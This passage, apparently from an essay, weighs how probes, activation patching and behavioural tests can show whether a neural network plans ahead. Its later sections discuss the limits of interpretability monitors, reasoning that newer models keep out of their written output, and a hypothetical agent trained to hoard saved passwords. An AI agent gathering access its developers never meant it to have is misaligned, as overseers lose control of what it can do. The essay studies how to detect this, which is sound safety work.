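Passing the probe test raises the probability that a network plans by only eight points, because many networks that don't plan also pass it. Passing the patching test raises the probability much more, mostly because few networks that don't plan pass that test.

The 85% therefore depends on the 5% estimate. If networks that use a forecast without comparing outcomes often pass the patching test, the 5% might be 35% instead, and two positive results would raise the probability to only 44%. A positive result is also weaker evidence if a researcher tries 20 separate patches and reports whichever one works. With a 5% chance of a false success each time, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A network that plans would almost certainly produce a success too, so the reported success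 would raise the probability from 28% to only 38%.

The tests may also overlap. If every network that passes the patching test would also pass the probe test, the probe adds no evidence to a positive patching result. The final odds are then 0.25 × 0.70/0.05 = 3.5, a probability of 78%.

### From a failed search to no foresight

The opposite argument starts from a negative result:

1. Researchers searched a network for a plan and found none.
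2. If the network had a plan, they would have found it.
3. If the network has no plan, it has no foresight.

Therefore, the network has no foresight.

Better methods can make researchers more likely to find a plan if there is one. The last premise would still be false, because behaviour can suit the future without any plan.

A search may miss a plan in an unexpected format. Probes for an ordered list of moves found little in the Sokoban agent, which stored its route square by square. *Excess Separability* points out more generally that a negative result from a linear probe shows only that the probe couldn't read the property in linear form at the chosen place. More flexible probes could find other formats, but they are also more likely to compute the property themselves instead of reading it from the network.

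In the invented example, if the probe detects 95% of networks that plan, a negative result lowers the probability that the network plans from 20% to 3%. But suppose there is an even chance that the researcher is looking for the wrong format, in which case the probe gives a positive result 60% of the time, whether or not the network plans. A negative result then lowers the probability to only 12%.

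A plan may also be spread over several parts of a network. In Gemma-3-27B, no single attention head mattered on its own, and changing the outputs of the three heads that attended most strongly from the line break to the rhyme word had almost no effect. Changing the top five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time, and adding more, up to ten, made little further difference. A researcher who tested only the top three could have concluded that the line break played no part.

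A probe can also miss a plan when conditions change. Richens and colleagues note that researchers fit a probe to a particular agent and environment, and may need to retrain it if either changes. A probe that detected an agent's planned routes in one building might fail in another because the agent still plans but represents the new routes differently.

Before relying on a negative result, researchers can try the same method on a network known to have a plan. If the method misses that plan, its failure to find one elsewhere is weak evidence that none exists. Liu and Chen used planted pathways in this way to show which kinds of hidden pathway their check could detect. Even a method that finds a planted structure may miss one that training has produced in another form.

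Finding no plan wouldn't rule out foresight, even if the search could detect any plan. The squirrel and the maze agent both act in ways that suit the future, though neither has a plan. The squirrel's yearly clock prepares it for winter without representing what would happen if it stayed thin, and the maze agent goes left because of a stored value of 8.1.

### What a clean scan leaves open

Safety researchers look for plans partly to learn whether a system will act towards a distant, unwanted outcome. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, as optimistic that looking inside systems can demonstrate misalignment (the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend), "but failure to do so tells us little".

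Developers have reasons to want such tools soon. Lindsey (2026) explains in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* of 3 December 2026 that it may become harder to catch problems by reading what models write, because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

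Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand networks' mechanisms fully. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar change at Google DeepMind. Progress has been easier on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them. But in his update, Lindsey does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

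More reliable tools would still miss foresight that needs no plan. Suppose training rewards a software agent for finishing projects quickly, and the passwords it happens to save often help it finish sooner several days later. Training could pass this reward back to the act of saving a password, just as it passed the reward at C back to the choice at S in the maze. The agent would then collect passwords wherever it worked, without representing what it might later do with them. A scan for a plan to misuse the passwords would correctly find nothing, but the agent would still gather access that its developers never meant it to have.

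Developers could find this behavior by watching the agent in ordinary projects, but to learn what drives it, they would need to change the conditions. If they tell the agent that saved passwords no longer work and it keeps saving them, it is probably following a stored habit. If it stops, it may be predicting the consequences, or it may have learned a rule about passwords that don't work. They could then block its usual route to access and see whether it finds another. An agent that found other routes in several unfamiliar settings would be more worrying than one that kept repeating a useless step, because blocking one route wouldn't be enough to stop it.

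Findings from inside a network can't replace tests like these, because a network can represent a future and still not act on it. In some puzzles, Leela represented the solution but chose a different move.

Behavioural tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to try. In the invented example of the two valleys, a squirrel has a 97.7% chance of being ready for each winter in its home valley. If the winters are independent, it has a 79% chance of passing ten annual tests in a row, and a biologist could not tell from those results that it would usually fail in the higher valley. If the biologist had looked inside the squirrel and found that only day length triggers the fattening, she could have predicted that failure without moving the squirrel uphill.
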